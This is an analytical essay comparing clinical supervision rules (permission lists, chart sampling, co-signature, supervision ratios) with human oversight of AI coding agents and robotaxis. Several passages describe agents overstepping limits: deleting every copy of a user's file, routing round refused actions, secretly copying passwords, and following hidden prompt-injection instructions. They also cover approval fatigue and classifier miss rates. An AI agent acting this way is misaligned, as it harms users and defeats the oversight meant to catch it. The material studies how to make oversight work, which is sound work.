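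Some triggers need no clinical judgement. Under the job description in Pulse, any patient who returns because the first consultation with the PA did not lead to a diagnosis and successful treatment must see a GP. A receptionist could enforce much of this rule using the appointment book. But the rule only helps patients whose illness allows time for a second visit.

### Whether staff follow referral rules

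Clear criteria for calling for help don't guarantee that staff will call. In *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005), Hillman, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce an emergency team or carry on as before. Ward staff in the first group were to call the team when a patient met set criteria, such as a dangerously fast breathing rate, or seriously worried them. They called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The trial is old and did not study PAs or NPs, and the hospitals had only recently adopted the system. Still, many of the criteria were numerical thresholds, so vague wording can't explain all the missed calls.

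A list can also give less protection than intended even when delegates follow it. In DAUK's survey of more than 680 British doctors, respondents said they were often asked to prescribe drugs or order x-rays on behalf of PAs, who aren't allowed to do either. A PA who asks is following the rule, but if the doctor signs without assessing the patient, the PA has in effect made the decision. DAUK campaigns for tighter limits, and its survey doesn't show how often doctors signed this way.

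### Permission lists for AI agents

Software can enforce a permission list more strictly than a hospital can. A PA who lacks the privilege to perform a procedure can still physically do it, but an agent without access to a payment system can't pay anyone. The simplest list therefore names the tools an agent may use. Like a clinical list, it can put actions with very different consequences under one entry. For example, "delete a file" covers both a temporary copy and the only draft of a thesis.

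Developers have tried to add information about risk. Since its March 2025 version, the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to tools, has let suppliers label their tools. The labels cover whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. Two of these correspond roughly to reversibility and reach. If the supplier leaves the labels blank, the cautious default is that the tool may be destructive and may reach outside systems. But the labels are only hints, and the standard warns against relying on those from an untrusted supplier. They also describe the tool and not what it is used on, so they are the same for the thesis and the temporary copy.

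Claude Code's automated classifier comes closer to case-by-case judgment because it checks each proposed action, not just the tool. In Anthropic's evaluation, however, it missed 17% of real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user asked for.

Spending limits are easier to check, but it matters whether they apply to each purchase or to the total. An agent limited to $200 per purchase can make 30 purchases of $190 and spend $5,700 without breaking the rule. A daily limit on total spending would stop it after the first few.

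Other combinations are harder to foresee. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space and gives it two permissions. It may delete old backups, because the originals are still on the computer. It may also delete large files that have a backup, because the user could restore them. The agent checks that a video has a backup and marks the video for deletion. It then clears out the old backups, including that one, and deletes the video. Each permission was sensible and each step looked reversible when the agent checked it, but the agent has deleted every copy of the video, which the user would never have approved.

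Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits which abilities an agent may combine. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. The three are processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. The rule targets attacks in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. An assistant that may read incoming email, open the user's files and send messages could follow a stranger's hidden instruction to send out a passport scan, using only permitted actions. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this.

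Meta's rule would not have saved the video, since no untrusted input was involved. To save it, the software would have had to check for another copy immediately before each deletion and refuse to delete the last one.

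## Chart review and co-signature

A permission list applies before a delegate acts, and chart review afterwards can find mistakes that the list did not prevent. Some rules also require the supervisor to co-sign the record or order to show that the review happened.

### How many charts states require

Texas lets the physician and the NP decide how many charts to review. Three other states set numbers for NPs:

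| State | Charts the physician must review |
|---|---|
| Mississippi | A random 10% each month, or 20 charts if that is fewer |
| Missouri | 10% every 14 days, and 20% of charts in which the NP prescribed a controlled drug |
| Tennessee | 20%, and every chart in which the NP prescribed a controlled drug |

How the charts are chosen affects how useful these percentages are. Under the Mississippi State Board of Medical Licensure's *Part 2630 Collaboration*, the physician or an algorithm in the record system picks the sample, and a case the physician and NP have already discussed can count as one chart. The NP probably raised that case because it worried her, so counting it leaves fewer charts in which the physician could find mistakes she didn't notice. Missouri's statute, as LegalFix and CounselStack reproduce it, has the NP submit the charts, and if she also selects them, she could leave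 out the worst.

The Tennessee Board of Medical Examiners' 2016 *FAQ* applies to PAs as well. Zivian Health, which serves NPs who need a collaborating physician, still lists the same percentages for NPs. The physician must also personally review a case when the patient asks, when review is medically indicated, or when a prescription falls outside the written protocol. The physician has ten days to do this, and a patient may finish a short course of opioids before the review happens.

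For PAs, the AMA's *Physician assistant scope of practice* (2018) counted 20 states that required a physician to co-sign a percentage or number of charts. KFF's *Physician Assistant Scope of Practice Laws* (June 2021) found that 36 of 51 jurisdictions (the states plus Washington, D.C.) let the practice decide on co-signature, and the other 15 did not. There are probably fewer than 15 now. According to News From The States, Maine has joined seven other states that don't require PAs to have a supervisor. Virginia, one of the AMA's 20, has passed a law letting PAs with three years of full-time experience work without a practice agreement.

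AAPA, the PAs' professional association, wants every state to leave the matter to the practice, and its *PA State Practice Environment* (2026) makes this one of four "foundational" criteria for grading states. AAPA (2026) also reported more than 30 state legislative wins by late August, though these included changes to other PA laws.

The number of states that require co-signatures is a poor measure of how much physicians must read. In 2018 Hawaii had no co-signature rule, so the AMA left it out of the 20 states that did. But a supervising physician there had seven working days to review the record of every patient a PA saw. Kentucky was among the 20 even though it let each practice decide how many notes were enough. California, also among the 20, required review of at least ten charts a month in at least ten months of the year. Massachusetts required review only of Schedule II prescriptions,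 within 96 hours. Alaska set no number but required the PA and physician to be in contact every month.

### What a sample can catch

Suppose a delegate makes k errors in a month, each in a different chart. The supervisor reads a random share s of the charts and notices a share d of the errors in the charts she reads. (In this section, d includes errors she notices too late to help the patient.) Her chance of catching any particular error is s × d, and her chance of missing all of them is (1 − s·d)^k. The chance that she catches at least one is therefore

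1 − (1 − s·d)^k

With five errors and a 10% sample, a reviewer who notices every error in the charts she reads has a 41% chance of catching at least one. If she notices only half of them, the chance falls to 23%. Because s and d enter the formula only as a product, halving the share of errors she notices lowers the chance as much as halving the share of charts she reads. A Tennessee physician who reads 20% of charts and notices half of the errors in them is as likely to catch at least one as a physician who reads 10% and notices them all.

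If a busy NP sees 400 patients a month, Mississippi's cap of 20 charts limits review to 5% of the total. The chance of catching at least one of five errors then falls to 23% for a perfect reviewer and 12% for one who notices half.

Even these figures overstate the review's value, since catching one error still leaves the other four. On average, a reviewer who reads 10% of charts and notices half of the errors in them catches 5% of all errors, however many there are. If the delegate makes a single disastrous mistake in the month, the reviewer has a 5% chance of finding it. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one of five errors, this reviewer would have to read 74% of the charts.

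Sampling is much better at finding habits. An NP who prescribes the wrong dose to every patient with a certain condition might repeat the error 30 times in a month. The same reviewer, reading 10% of charts, has a 79% chance of noticing it at least once, and correcting the habit could protect many later patients. A month of clean charts is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because a reviewer who notices little also reports clean charts.

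### Aiming at risky cases

A supervisor with time to review 40 charts can catch more errors by choosing the riskiest ones. Suppose that 40 of the NP's 400 charts involve high-risk drugs or abnormal test results, and that these 40 contain three of the month's five errors. If the supervisor notices half of the errors in the charts she reads, she will catch an average of 0.25 errors in a random sample of 40. If she reads the 40 risky charts instead, she will catch an average of 1.5, and her chance of catching at least one rises from 23% to 88%.

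The gain depends on knowing where the errors are. The supervisor would never learn of the two errors in the other 360 charts. If the delegate began making new mistakes in routine cases, a purely targeted review would miss them.

She could instead read 30 of the risky charts and 10 chosen at random from the rest. The average number of errors she catches falls to about 1.15, nearly all of them in the risky group. She will find almost no errors in the random charts in any one month, but over a year she will read 120 of them, which gives her a rough check on whether she has defined the risky group correctly.

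Missouri and Tennessee both combine a general sample of charts with closer review of controlled drugs. As with drug lists, a drug's controlled status is a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. Tennessee's other triggers for review are more closely related to clinical risk. A prescription outside the protocol is a warning sign for almost any drug, and a patient who asks for a review may know something that isn't in the chart.

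### What the reviewer can see

A chart contains mostly what the delegate noticed and wrote down. Tennessee has the physician review the history, examination and treatment data that the delegate gathered. If a nurse practitioner never listened to the patient's heart, the physician may notice that the heart exam is missing. But if the nurse practitioner listened and missed a murmur, the chart will show normal heart sounds, and the physician has no reason to doubt them. The chance of catching an error like this can be close to zero, no matter how carefully the physician reads.

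Radiology allows a stronger kind of review. At many teaching hospitals, a resident reads urgent scans overnight and an attending reads the same images in the morning, so the attending can spot a small fracture that the resident's report doesn't mention. A disagreement doesn't prove the resident wrong, since two experienced radiologists can also disagree about a faint shadow. Some corrections also make no difference to the patient. Finding the fracture may mean calling her back for a cast, but rewording the description of a harmless cyst doesn't change her care. A hospital that wants to learn from re-reads therefore has to count changes in care separately from changes in the report.

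Supervisors often summarise reviews as a concordance rate, the share of reviewed decisions the reviewer agrees with. This rate depends on both the delegate's skill and the reviewer's attention, so a physician who signs everything unread has perfect concordance with every delegate. If a reviewer never objects to correct decisions but notices only half of the errors, their concordance with a delegate who errs in 2% of cases is 99%. The rate is also 99% if the delegate errs in 10% of cases and the reviewer notices only a tenth of the errors.

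Planting known errors is one way to separate the two, as Anthropic did when it inserted a dangerous command into testers' sessions. A clinic could mix a few altered or invented records into a physician's review queue and count how many she flags. The share she flags would estimate d directly, and the clinic could then work out roughly how many errors she misses in real charts. If the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, the estimate of d would be too high.

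### Signing without reading

Careful review takes more time than some physicians have. A Tennessee physician who supervises five NPs, each seeing 400 patients a month, must review at least 400 charts a month. Reading them at five minutes each takes 33 hours, while signing them all unread might take less than one. AAPA (2019) argues that time spent co-signing is time taken from patients, and asks for record systems that let physicians sign "quickly and conveniently". The request is reasonable if the signature adds nothing, but quick signing also makes it easier to skip the reading.

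Some supervising physicians are paid by the person they supervise. Martin and Alexander's *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements* reports a 2017 survey of advanced practice nurses in 29 states that restricted at least one nursing role. One in five said that they or their employer paid a fee to a collaborating physician. Nurses who themselves paid to maintain an agreement paid a median of $500 a month. Single Aim Health's *How Much Does a Collaborating Physician Cost?*, a price guide from a company in this market, gives a range of $500 to $1,200.

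If a $500 monthly fee bought only chart review, Mississippi's maximum of 20 charts would come to $25 a chart. A physician who spends six minutes on each chart earns the $500 in two hours, while one who signs them unread earns it in a few minutes. A physician who finds a lot of fault may also lose the nurse as a client. The nurse has reason to avoid conflict too, since some nurses in the survey took months to replace a supervisor. The fee can pay for careful reading and may also cover consultations, but a flat monthly payment doesn't reward the physician for finding errors.

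Fees were most common where the physician was least likely to see the nurse at work. Martin and Alexander found that 13% of nurses who shared an office or clinic with their physician reported a fee, compared with 35% of those whose physician worked outside their town. About 57% of nurses said their supervising physician reviewed records, though not every state in the survey required it. Since 94% had discussed at least one case with their physician team in the past month, many nurses were getting advice on cases they chose while the rest went unchecked. The survey came from the national council of nursing boards, which opposes these agreements, and nurses may not know about every review. *Exploring Collaborative Practice Agreements Between Nurse Practitioners And Physicians*, a Florida study, found a similar gap in the written agreements, with 24% of NPs reporting that theirs contained no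 terms of collaboration.

The law gives physicians mixed incentives to read the charts they sign. In Tennessee, a supervising physician must ensure that her delegate meets the standard of care across the whole practice, including for patients whose charts she never reviewed, and the board may discipline her if the delegate breaks the rules. That should encourage her to look for problems. But she is also responsible for charts outside her sample, so reading the sample protects her only partly, while signing it at least lets her show that she met the quota.

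Texas law could discourage physicians from reading charts carefully. A physician's liability there can depend on whether they had reason to think the NP incompetent, and a careful review might give them that reason. Ignoring the charts altogether would breach the agreement, but a physician who skimmed them might be hard to catch. A state can try to define a meaningful review, as Utah has done in draft for AI, but it also needs a way to check that one took place.

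A California case shows how far supervision can lapse. Sarah Erny, an NP, opened her own practice near San Luis Obispo and prescribed controlled substances such as testosterone. Her supervising physician, Anika Moore, lived in Massachusetts and believed Erny was working in a clinic alongside other physicians. According to MDedge, state and county investigators found that Moore had never reviewed any patient's medical records. JUCM's *Physician Fined for Lax Supervision of NP* reports that Moore was fined $25,000 for unlawful supervision and Erny $20,000 for presenting herself as a physician.

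Moore reviewed no charts at all, which is different from signing them unread. Even a very small amount of review can have some value, since she would probably have learned from a single chart that her delegate was running a practice she knew nothing about. Alan Ayers, senior editor of JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, says that supervising physicians are routinely fined or sued along with the NPs they supervise. The prospect of a fine was evidently not enough to make Moore ask for a chart.

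### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents also approve things they haven't read. Like a concordance rate, the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is ambiguous, since most of the prompts may have been harmless. But Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

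In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was similar among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and those who didn't (67%), and the difference could easily be chance.

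Reviewing an agent's code can miss harmful actions, because an action may leave no trace in the code. For example, an agent can copy the user's passwords to a stranger's server and then write a flawless program. A developer who reads only the program would miss the theft, just as a physician who reads only the discharge letter could miss an error in the drug orders.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended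 to approve with less scrutiny, and showed no sign of making up for it with other safeguards. The survey relied on volunteers' self-reports, so its percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did. The rest may have no regular equivalent of chart review to catch problems that got through approval.

Approval prompts are often hard to judge even when the user reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt might show a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. These are reports of problems, so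 they can't show how often approvals go well.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. This is a problem for any scheme that grants an agent more autonomy after a long run of approvals. If users approved the last 200 requests without reading them, those approvals are not evidence that the agent is reliable.

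A refusal can also fail to block everything the user meant to block. One person interviewed for the study turned down several requests, and the agent then continued a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. A PA whose supervisor rejects a prescription would normally understand that they should discuss a similar drug before prescribing it, but an agent's permission system may record only that the agent can't run one particular command.

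Adding a human reviewer to an automated one may help less than their separate catch rates suggest. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the classifier missed 116. The testers caught six of these, but would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's. Together, the two would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. Some commands are probably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. Two physicians with the same training may likewise overlook the same errors, so a second signature can add little even when both read the chart.

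### When the machine answers first

Besides fatigue, reviewers can miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Clicking "approve" nearly always takes less effort than explaining what is wrong.

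Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. Twelve errors in 40 is high for a real product, but rarer errors might be even harder to stay alert for.

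Training doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after taking a 20-hour course on AI. All could consult a chatbot's recommendations, but half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others after adjustment, even though they were free to ignore the chatbot.

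Reviewers can abandon a correct answer after seeing an AI system's wrong one, even if they made up their own minds first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But in 23 cases, a physician had the right answer, the system had the wrong one, and the physician thought that at least one cited source supported the system's answer. The physicians kept their right answer in only eight of those cases. When they thought that none of the sources supported the system's wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases.

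The effect can be much smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and correct advice corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Some evidence from real clinics also suggests that physicians don't simply copy what a chatbot gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared physicians' notes for patients who had used a chatbot before the visit with notes for patients who hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. However, the comparison did not test whether physicians would notice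 a particular mistake by the chatbot.

Giving reviewers more information could help or hurt, depending on what it is. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review. This is only an association, and careful people may inspect more diffs. In the dermatology study, physicians also saw sources, but wrong answers were more persuasive when the sources seemed to support them. A diff shows what the agent did, while a citation is offered to support the system's conclusion. An approval prompt that lists the files a command will delete is more like a diff, but one that explains why the agent thinks the deletion is safe may only make the user more willing to approve it.

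## How many delegates one supervisor may oversee

Even a supervisor who reads charts carefully and takes every call can run out of time if she has too many delegates. Supervision ratios are meant to prevent this.

### State caps and Medicare's limit of four

An older AMA chart listed 39 states that limited how many PAs one physician could supervise. The number is probably lower now, because eight states no longer require PAs to have a supervisor. Other states have raised their caps. Florida, for example, went from four PAs per physician to ten in 2021. A cap affects NPs only where the law ties them to a physician, so it has no effect in the 27 full-practice states after any supervised period at the start of their careers.

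Texas's cap of seven counts full-time equivalents, so a physician there could sign agreements with 14 half-time NPs. If the physician meets monthly with each, 14 part-timers could take more time than seven full-timers. The cap doesn't apply in hospitals, which usually have other physicians nearby, or in practices for underserved patients, which may not have any. The exemption for those practices probably reflects a shortage of physicians more than a lower need for supervision.

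Medicare's rule for anesthesia limits something different, which is how many operations one physician may cover at the same moment. Medicare pays an anesthesiologist, a physician who specialises in anesthesia, for the "medical direction" of up to four concurrent cases, according to the regulation reproduced by FindLaw (2025). Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, lists seven things the anesthesiologist must do for each patient:

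- examine and evaluate the patient beforehand
- prescribe the anesthesia plan
- take part personally in the procedure, including induction (putting the patient under) and emergence (waking the patient)
- make sure that a qualified anesthetist performs any step the anesthesiologist doesn't
- check on the anesthetic frequently
- stay physically present and available for emergencies
- provide any care the patient needs afterwards

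If an anesthesiologist oversees more than four cases at once or skips a required step, Medicare classes the work as "medical supervision", which generally pays less than "medical direction". According to CMS, the anesthesiologist receives 50% of the solo fee for each directed case. Directing four similar cases at once therefore earns twice as much as doing one alone, which gives physicians and hospitals a reason to work at the limit.

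The limit of four doesn't seem to come from safety research. AANA's *Supervision and medical direction made simple* says the government created the payment rule in 1982 to curb billing fraud by anesthesiologists. AANA represents nurse anesthetists and has an interest in telling the history this way, but the rule's seven steps do read like proof that a physician did enough to earn the fee.

### Complications at 23 hospitals

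In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, Burns and colleagues (2022) examined whether patients do worse when their anesthesiologist covers more operations at once. They began with 866,453 adults who had major inpatient surgery, other than heart surgery, at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They used sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations the anesthesiologist was covering during each patient's surgery. For example, if she covered four operations for the first hour of a three-hour procedure and two for the rest, the average was 2.7.

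The investigators then matched patients by patient, operation and hospital characteristics, which left 578,815 people in four groups. The smallest group was the 48,555 patients whose anesthesiologist covered only their operation. The main comparisons were among the other three groups. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of serious complication, such as heart problems, breathing problems or infections.

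| Average operations covered | Patients | Death or serious complication | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | 1 (baseline) |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |

The busiest group had 14% more bad outcomes than the baseline, or about one extra for every 145 patients. The middle group had about one extra for every 525. The busiest group also did worse than the middle one, with an odds ratio of 1.10, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality*. The outcome combines deaths with complications, so the 14% is not the increase in deaths alone.

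Hospitals chose the ratios, so something else could explain the difference. On a day when several people are off sick, an anesthesiologist may cover more rooms while the recovery ward is also short of nurses. Suppose an unrecorded problem like this doubles a patient's risk. If it affected 25% of patients in the busiest group and 10% in the baseline group, it would account for the whole 14% increase. That would be a large imbalance to remain after matching, but the increase is small enough that hidden differences are still a serious possibility.

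Hidden differences between cases could also have made high ratios look safer than they are. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the investigators, says in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that anesthesiologists think covering four rooms "should be reserved for situations where we think it's safe". If hospitals follow that advice, the busiest group would contain easier cases, and matching on recorded characteristics might not fully correct for this. The steady rise from group to group is consistent with a real effect of workload, but also with staff shortages that worsen as ratios rise. Kheterpal says other researchers need to replicate the finding.

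The study covered only operations in which an anesthesiologist directed other staff, mainly nurse anesthetists, so it can't show what happens when nurse anesthetists work without an anesthesiologist. It also measured how many operations the anesthesiologist covered, but not whether she was ever unavailable when a patient needed her.

### When two delegates need help at once

A supervisor with several delegates may be fully occupied with one when another needs her. If each of n delegates independently needs her for a share q of the time, the chance that two or more need her at any given moment is

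1 − (1 − q)^n − n·q·(1 − q)^(n−1)

The second term is the chance that nobody needs her, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. With q at 10%, two delegates clash 1% of the time, four clash 5% of the time and eight clash 19% of the time. Doubling the delegates from four to eight more than triples the chance of a clash.

| Delegates | Each needs help 2% of the time | Each needs help 10% of the time | Each needs help 20% of the time |
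|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 5% | 18% |
| 8 | 1% | 19% | 50% |

Eight delegates who each need help 2% of the time clash about as often as two who each need it 10% of the time. A cap on the number of delegates does not account for how often each one needs help. Under Texas law, seven NPs fresh from training count the same as seven with 20 years' experience, though the new ones will probably call far more often. A cap low enough for the first group would waste much of the physician's time with the second. Lowering q, for example by giving delegates simpler cases, can reduce clashes as much as cutting their number, but it helps only if q falls because the delegates need less help and not because they are afraid to ask.

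Supervisors can also share their delegates. If two supervisors each oversee four delegates separately, and each delegate needs help 10% of the time, at least one supervisor will have two or more delegates needing help at once about 10% of the time. If either supervisor can help any of the eight, the ratio is still one to four, but someone has to wait only when three or more need help at once, which happens about 4% of the time. Sharing works less well when a supervisor doesn't know the other's patients.

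Average ratios can mislead too. If one anesthesiologist covers one operation and a colleague covers four, the department averages 2.5 operations per anesthesiologist. But four of the five patients share their anesthesiologist with three others, so the average over patients is 3.4. The average over patients is more relevant to their care, because each patient is affected by how busy her own anesthesiologist is. *The anesthetizing sites supervised to anesthesiologist ratio*, a review of how departments measure this ratio, notes that an average over cases must be a harmonic mean to match the average over anesthesiologists.

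All of these calculations assume that delegates need help at unrelated times. Suppose instead that four delegates start an eight-hour shift together and each needs the supervisor for the first 48 minutes, which is still 10% of the time. Three must wait, although she has nothing to do later in the day. If their shifts began 48 minutes apart, nobody would have to wait.

### The first operations of the day

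Operating rooms have this problem every morning, because many operations begin at about the same time. In *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, Epstein and Dexter (2012) studied a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. They identified the moments when an anesthesiologist should be present, such as induction, emergence, turning a patient over and dangerously low oxygen. Then they calculated how often there would have been a supervision lapse, meaning a period of at least five minutes with too few anesthesiologists to cover all these moments.

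Lapses would have occurred on 35% of days with one anesthesiologist for every two rooms, and on 99% of days with one for every three. Demand for anesthesiologists peaked by 8 a.m. on nearly every day.

A formula that assumes each room needs help independently would have badly underestimated how often there were too few anesthesiologists. At one anesthesiologist for every three rooms, 24 rooms have eight. If each room independently needed one 10% of the time, more than eight rooms would need one at once for about 12 seconds in a ten-hour day. In reality, the first operations of the day each needed an anesthesiologist for an average of 22 minutes, and many of those periods overlapped.

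An earlier simulation by Paoletti and Marty, based on data from French hospitals, had predicted the morning peak. According to Epstein and Dexter, the simulation estimated the risk of a lapse at 14% to 87% with one anesthesiologist for every two rooms. The risk was higher when operations were short, since patients are anesthetized and wake up more often, and lower when more rooms shared their anesthesiologists. Adding a "floater", an anesthesiologist with no assigned rooms, greatly reduced the risk.

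Most of the demand in Philadelphia was for routine steps. Abnormal vital signs accounted for only about 15% of the minutes in which a patient needed an anesthesiologist. A hospital can therefore avoid many lapses by staggering the first operations or bringing in more anesthesiologists early. When Epstein and Dexter left out the demand up to 8 a.m., the share of days with a lapse at a ratio of one to three fell from 99% to 14%. But it rose to 62% if the same staff also had to relieve colleagues for lunch and other breaks. At one to two, it was only 2% even with breaks. A hospital that saved money by hiring fewer anesthesiologists would therefore spend some of it on people to cover breaks.

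A calculated lapse doesn't prove that a patient went unsupervised, let alone that one was injured. In a letter replying to the study, Abouleish and Stead point out that a case can wait until an anesthesiologist is free, and that anesthesiologists cover for one another. The study already allowed for covering by assuming that any free anesthesiologist could go to any room. That assumption may be too generous when a patient is complicated or needs a nerve block that the available doctor can't do well. The objection about waiting is stronger, because a patient who is still awake can usually wait 20 minutes for induction, though it doesn't apply to a patient whose oxygen is falling.

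Some of the investigators' colleagues raised a different objection, that an experienced nurse anesthetist could handle a straightforward induction without an anesthesiologist in the room, as long as one was immediately available. If they are right, Medicare's requirement that the anesthesiologist take part causes some of the morning shortage, and relaxing it for easy cases would free anesthesiologists for harder ones.

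### Remote assistants for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have far more vehicles per supervisor than the clinical limits allow. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless taxis, or one for every 43 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The number of vehicles on the road per assistant was presumably lower, since some would have been parked or charging. The ratio may have changed since then. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) describes a planned fivefold expansion by the end of 2027, which implies that the fleet had reached about 4,000 by October.

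One assistant can cover so many vehicles because assistants don't watch them continuously. When a vehicle encounters something confusing, it sends a question that any available assistant with the right training can answer. Answering usually takes seconds, and the assistant then returns to a shared pool. The vehicle's software keeps driving and can reject the advice. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo said that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. An anesthesiologist, by contrast, has to examine every patient and check on each one frequently, even if nobody calls her.

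Seventy assistants can give each of 3,000 vehicles an average of at most 1.4 minutes of attention per hour, or about 2.3% of one assistant's time. The amount vehicles actually need is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he asked refused to say how often their remote staff step in. Waymo says that its vehicles need help less often per mile than they used to and that it plans staffing by city and time of day. If so, it could safely give each assistant more vehicles, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how much help each vehicle needs.

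Requests for human help can back up when many vehicles ask at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo vehicles got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

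A staff that is ample on an ordinary day can be far too small when many vehicles need help at once. If a fifth of a 3,000-vehicle fleet requested help at the same moment, 70 assistants would face 600 requests. At 30 seconds each, the last vehicles would wait about four minutes for an assistant, and some of the others would already have reached another dark signal.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The vehicles also got in one another's way. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, an assistant may have to move one robotaxi before another can leave. Answering requests in the order they arrive could send help to a vehicle that is still blocked.

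Two other companies describe ways to cope when assistants are overloaded. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will call in more of them, move requests to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Taking robotaxis out of service adjusts the number of active vehicles to the demand for help, which a fixed ratio can't do. Aurora says its driverless trucks should remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). This depends on having somewhere safe to stop. A robotaxi that stops in traffic, for example, may protect its passenger but delay an ambulance.

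A quick answer can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle that relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Nothing in that account suggests that the assistant was overworked, so hiring more assistants might not have prevented the incident.

### Following several software agents

There is no agreed limit on how many software agents one person can supervise. Researchers who study people controlling several robots use a measure called fan-out, which can give a rough upper bound. If an agent works alone for a period N and then needs a person for a period I, one person can serve at most

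(N + I) / I

agents. Suppose a programmer's coding agents each work for 27 minutes and then need three minutes of her time to answer a question or check a result. Her fan-out is 30 divided by 3, or ten agents.

She could manage ten agents only if each request arrived just as she finished the last. If each agent needs her 10% of the time, at random, two or more will need her at once about 26% of the time. She also has to recall what each agent was doing. If that adds three minutes to every request, the fan-out falls to 5.5, so she could manage only five agents even with perfect timing.

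Fan-out measures whether the supervisor has time to respond, but not how well she responds. Ten agents that each ask one question every half hour would send her 50 questions in two and a half hours. In Anthropic's test, people who had already seen 50 or more prompts rarely refused the dangerous command. Each of them was following a single agent, so the result may not apply exactly, but she would reach the fiftieth prompt sooner with more agents. She might then catch fewer errors even if no two requests overlapped.

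Requests from software agents may overlap more often than they would by chance. Agents that start similar jobs together can finish together, and a broken login service can stop all of them at once. Copies of the same model may also get stuck on the same problem. The programmer can stagger the jobs, much as a hospital can stagger its first operations. She can also limit the number of unanswered requests instead of the number of agents, for example by starting no new jobs while three requests are waiting.

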